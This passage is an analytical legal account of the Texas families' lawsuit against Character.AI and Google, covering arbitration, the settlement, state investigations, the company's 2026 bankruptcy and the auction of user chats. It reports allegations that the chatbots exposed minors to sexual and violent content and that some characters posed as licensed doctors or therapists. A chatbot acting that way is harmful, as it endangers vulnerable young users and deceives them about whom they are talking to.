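Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) called the decision "truly historic." It was a setback for Google because Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to sue it as the maker of a component of the app. She wrote that technology that merely resembled LaMDA would not have been enough, but Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology. The Texas complaint makes the same allegation on information and belief, so this part of the ruling rested on an allegation that had not yet been proved.

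Conway also rejected Google's argument that it could not be liable for aiding Character Technologies (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*). She thought one could infer from Google's internal research on LaMDA that Google actually knew the startup was distributing a defective product. She also thought Google's cloud services were tailored to the startup's needs, unlike the ordinary Twitter accounts in a Supreme Court case about terrorists.

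The law professor Eric Goldman doubts this reasoning. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he points out that Google's concerns predated the startup, and that either company might have dealt with them since. He is right that knowing about a model's risks in 2021 is different from knowing two years later that another company's app is defective. He also worries that the component theory could make any company that supplies a language model liable for whatever others build with it.

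The speech ruling drew the most criticism. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil-liberties group, asked Conway to allow an immediate appeal. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that putting words together to convey a message is the essence of speech, whatever tool a person uses. It says developers make expressive choices when they train a model, and users make more when they steer a conversation. It warns that if the output had no protection, the government could decide what chatbots may tell people. FIRE also notes that courts have long rejected lawsuits over the supposed effects of songs, books and games, and that early rulings on a new technology can shape the law for decades.

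Others made similar arguments. The digital rights group EFF warned that the government could ban chatbots that criticize it, and the industry group NetChoice also supported an immediate appeal. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling mistaken. By contrast, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged Conway not to dismiss the case.

FIRE has the better argument on whether the output is speech, because a character's reply conveys ideas as clearly as a line in a novel does. But FIRE sometimes writes as if Conway had ruled that the output is not speech, when she had only declined to decide. Establishing that the output is speech would not necessarily have ended the Texas case, because the First Amendment does not protect all speech, and it is less clear how it would apply to a missing parental control. Goldman thinks it would apply there too. In his view, an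 app's design is part of its maker's expression, and nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

The free speech defense also carried a risk for Character Technologies. FIRE describes a language model as "a product and transmitter of its developer's expression." If so, the chatbot's replies are at least partly the company's own content, which the Texas families needed to show to overcome Section 230. Goldman notes that relying on users' right to receive speech let the defendants avoid saying who had written that speech. Conway's order does not discuss Section 230.

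The Texas court could have considered the order's reasoning but did not have to follow it. A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other trial judges, even in the same district. Texas and Florida also belong to different federal appeals circuits, and Conway mostly applied Florida law to claims that a Texas judge would have decided under Texas law. These differences could have mattered to Google. In a 2018 case about hip implants, the appeals court that covers Texas threw out an aiding and abetting claim against the manufacturer's parent company because Texas courts had not recognized such a claim.

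## Arbitration, settlement and bankruptcy, 2025 to 2026

The Texas court never weighed these arguments because the defendants asked it to send the case to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case when the parties have agreed to it. They relied on a clause in Character.AI's terms of service. The families answered that J.F. and B.R. had disaffirmed any contract they might have made, canceling it because they were minors, and that the mothers had never made one.

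### Whether the terms of service bound the children

Magistrate Judge Roy Payne granted the request in April 2025. His brief order gives no explanation beyond "reasons orally assigned," according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). The order covered Google and the founders as well as Character Technologies, although the children's contract, if they had one, was only with Character Technologies. Courts sometimes let an outsider use an arbitration clause when the claims against it are closely tied to those against the company that wrote the clause, and Payne may have reasoned that way.

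The families' argument seems likely to succeed. In Texas, as in most states, a minor's contract is voidable, which means it stands until the minor cancels it. If a child cancels the terms of service, that would seem to cancel the arbitration clause too.

But the Supreme Court treats an arbitration clause as a separate agreement inside the larger contract. An arbitrator normally decides a challenge to the contract as a whole. A judge decides only if someone challenges the clause itself or says that no contract was ever formed. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Chicago applied this rule to a girl who had joined Snapchat at 11. It held that her age made the contract voidable but did not prevent it from existing, so an arbitrator had to decide whether she could get out of it, even though she was arguing that she had never validly agreed to arbitration. Some other judges have decided such questions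 themselves, and the Chicago ruling did not bind Payne.

The mothers were in a stronger position on their own claims. J.F. had hidden the app from his parents, so it is hard to see how A.F. could have agreed to its terms. But the most serious injuries were the children's, and the mothers were suing over those on the children's behalf.

### A.F.'s testimony

On September 16, 2025, A.F. described the arbitration at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on chatbots and children. She spoke as "Jane Doe," but her written testimony carries the initials she uses in the lawsuit. Garcia also testified.

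A.F. told the senators that J.F. was living in a residential treatment center and needed constant monitoring to keep him alive. She said Character Technologies had forced the family into arbitration and then refused to take part. According to her, the company had relied on a contract that J.F. had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. She also said the company had made J.F. give a deposition, or sworn testimony, while he was in a mental health institution and against the advice of the staff treating him.

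The company denied that it had offered A.F. $100 or argued that its liability was limited to that amount. The two accounts could both be true, because a company can have a cap in its terms without having invoked it yet. Her complaint that the company refused to participate is harder to reconcile with the deposition, unless she meant that it would not let the arbitration reach a hearing on the merits. No arbitration record is public, so outsiders can't check either account. A.F. also objected to this secrecy and said the company was fighting to keep the lawsuit out of public view.

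### One child's claims return to court

In October 2025 Payne lifted the stay, the order that had paused the court case, for one of the two children. An arbitrator had found that the child's claims fell outside the arbitration clause, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). The arbitrator did not decide whether the app had hurt anyone.

Mealey's identifies the child only as "one minor plaintiff." This is weak evidence that the child was B.R., because J.F. turned 18 during 2025 and may already have been an adult. But legal reporters often keep calling plaintiffs minors throughout a lawsuit, and A.F.'s testimony suggests that J.F.'s arbitration was active that September, so the ruling could easily have been about him. The other child's claims presumably remained in arbitration until the settlement.

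The defendants had lost part of what they won in April and now faced one Texas child's strict liability and negligence claims in court. Five months earlier, Judge Conway had let most of Garcia's case go ahead in Florida.

### The settlement

In early January 2026 the parties told the courts that they had reached a settlement in principle, meaning they still had to sign the final terms. MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) reports that the settlement covered parents in Colorado, Florida, New York and Texas. The five lawsuits were Garcia's, the Texas one, and three that families in Colorado and New York had filed in September 2025. The founders were also part of the agreement.

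The parties did not disclose the terms, either at the time or in a later joint statement, and the defendants did not admit liability. It is therefore unknown how much the Texas families received, how the defendants divided the cost or whether the company promised to change anything. Settling does not imply that the company expected to lose. One ruling had already gone against it, and it faced claims from five families, two of which had lost a child. The families would have had to prove that the app caused the harm.

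A judge normally has to approve a child's settlement, because otherwise a parent could sign away the child's claims for too little. B.R. was 12 or 13, so her part of the agreement would have needed approval. J.F. was 18 and could in principle sign for himself, although he had been in residential treatment four months earlier. The newest item on Law360's page for *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc* is the news of the settlement on January 7. That page lists articles rather than docket entries, so it does not show whether a judge approved the agreement or dismissed the case.

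### Changes to the app

Character Technologies changed its product several times while the case was going on, but the dates only partly support the idea that the lawsuit prompted the changes. The company's separate model for under-18s came before the Texas suit. Three days after the families sued, it announced that parental controls would follow in early 2025.

The first of these, introduced in March 2025, was a weekly email telling parents how long their child spent on the app and which characters the child talked to most. It did not show the chats, and the child had to set it up by adding a parent's email address, so it probably would not have helped J.F.'s parents.

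The largest change, the October 2025 ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, took effect that November. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called the ban and the accompanying measures "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators and did not mention the Texas suit. By then Garcia's case had survived the motions to dismiss, three more families had sued and two of the mothers had testified in the Senate, so the Texas case was at most one cause among several. In 2026 the company also announced closer monitoring of conversations and more help for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

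A group of state attorneys general later told the bankruptcy court that the ban was not enough. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they objected that the ban applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, that it does not cover a feature called Stories, and that a new owner could drop it at any time because it is voluntary. The first objection matters most for a child like B.R., who presumably registered as someone older.

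### The states

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Character.AI on December 12, 2024, three days after the families sued. The lawsuit probably did not prompt the investigation, which he announced together with investigations of 14 other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord, over children's privacy and safety. An inquiry that broad likely took more than three days to prepare. In August 2025 he opened another, into whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

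Other states told the bankruptcy court in a notice that several of them had begun investigating after a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's description of that lawsuit matches Garcia's Florida case. The investigators found possible violations that included exposing minors to sexual and violent content and letting chatbots pose as licensed professionals. These overlap with the Texas families' allegations, but no court has tested the states' findings. The states tried to negotiate terms with the company but "could not reach agreement."

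Kentucky was the only state whose attorney general had sued by October 2026. It sued the company and the founders on January 8, 2026, the day after news of the families' settlement broke. A private settlement does not stop a state from enforcing its own laws. According to company records cited in Kentucky's complaint, people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. Since users declared their own ages, the true number of minors was almost certainly higher. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board brought a separate action over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

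### Why the company went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself under court supervision. The chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company's lawyers wrote that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had left the company without enough cash.

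The lawsuits probably hurt the company, but it would be wrong to say they bankrupted it. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*) and had more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, treats the bankruptcy as evidence about the whole industry, which is a lot to conclude from one company that had lost its founders to Google two years earlier. The cost of the January settlement is secret, so outsiders can't work out how much of the company's financial trouble came from the lawsuits.

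### What bankruptcy means for people with claims

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Plaintiffs have to submit claims in the bankruptcy instead. Those with injury claims are usually paid after lenders who hold collateral and after the costs of the bankruptcy. States can generally continue cases that enforce their laws, such as Kentucky's, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy.

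If Character Technologies had already paid the Texas families, its bankruptcy filing probably changed little for them. If it still owed them money, they would most likely join the other unsecured creditors and might receive only part of what they were owed. Google and the founders did not file for bankruptcy, so any payments they had agreed to make should be safer.

According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A buyer would get the app without inheriting the old injury claims, which would attach to the money from the sale instead. Courts allow this because few people would buy a bankrupt company along with its lawsuits. But a family that discovers past harm after the sale may be able to sue only a company with no assets left.

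Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property. Their transition services agreement is dated September 18, more than three weeks before the filing. Faisal reports that the license covers training and safety code but not user data or finished models. Disney would also acquire "certain Company claims," meaning Character Technologies' own rights to sue, not families' claims against it.

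### The sale of the chats

The rest of the business included the app, the models and the stored conversations. On November 14 the company picked Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for these assets, at $10 million in cash plus some liabilities. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. The company then disclosed that the backer was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. A judge approved the opening bid on November 24, according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

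The day before, 42 attorneys general had objected. Giella's article lists 41 states and the District of Columbia, but not Texas. The attorneys general said the deal would not require the buyer to follow the company's privacy policy, honor requests to delete data or refrain from selling the chats again. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the data included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Some of the chats were about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and some were sexual conversations with children.

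The states relied heavily on a line in the company's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of customer data if a company has told customers that it will not transfer their data to outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) argues that Character.AI's policy made no such promise and allowed transfers. If that is right, the states' strongest arguments lie in their own consumer protection laws and in COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. Bot Mutiny also reports that the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, nevertheless said the sale needed a privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court on customers' data.

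Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a bid the company valued at more than $32 million. Faisal puts the cash part at $24.7 million. With Disney's $20 million, the cash total is $44.7 million, which is less than the company's debts even before it pays its bankruptcy lawyers. The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer, and said chat histories would move with the platform so that existing users could keep them. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) also says that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or data.

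This concession gives the states much of what they wanted, but they had asked the court to keep out chats that users "created when they were minors," whereas the company promised to leave out the accounts of "under-18 users." J.F. was a minor when he wrote to his characters and is an adult now. B.R. is still a child, but the company may have her recorded as an adult. Unless the final terms are broader than the announcement, or the company has deleted or set aside their chats because of the lawsuit, both J.F.'s and B.R.'s conversations could pass to the new owner. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the two sales for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around December 31.
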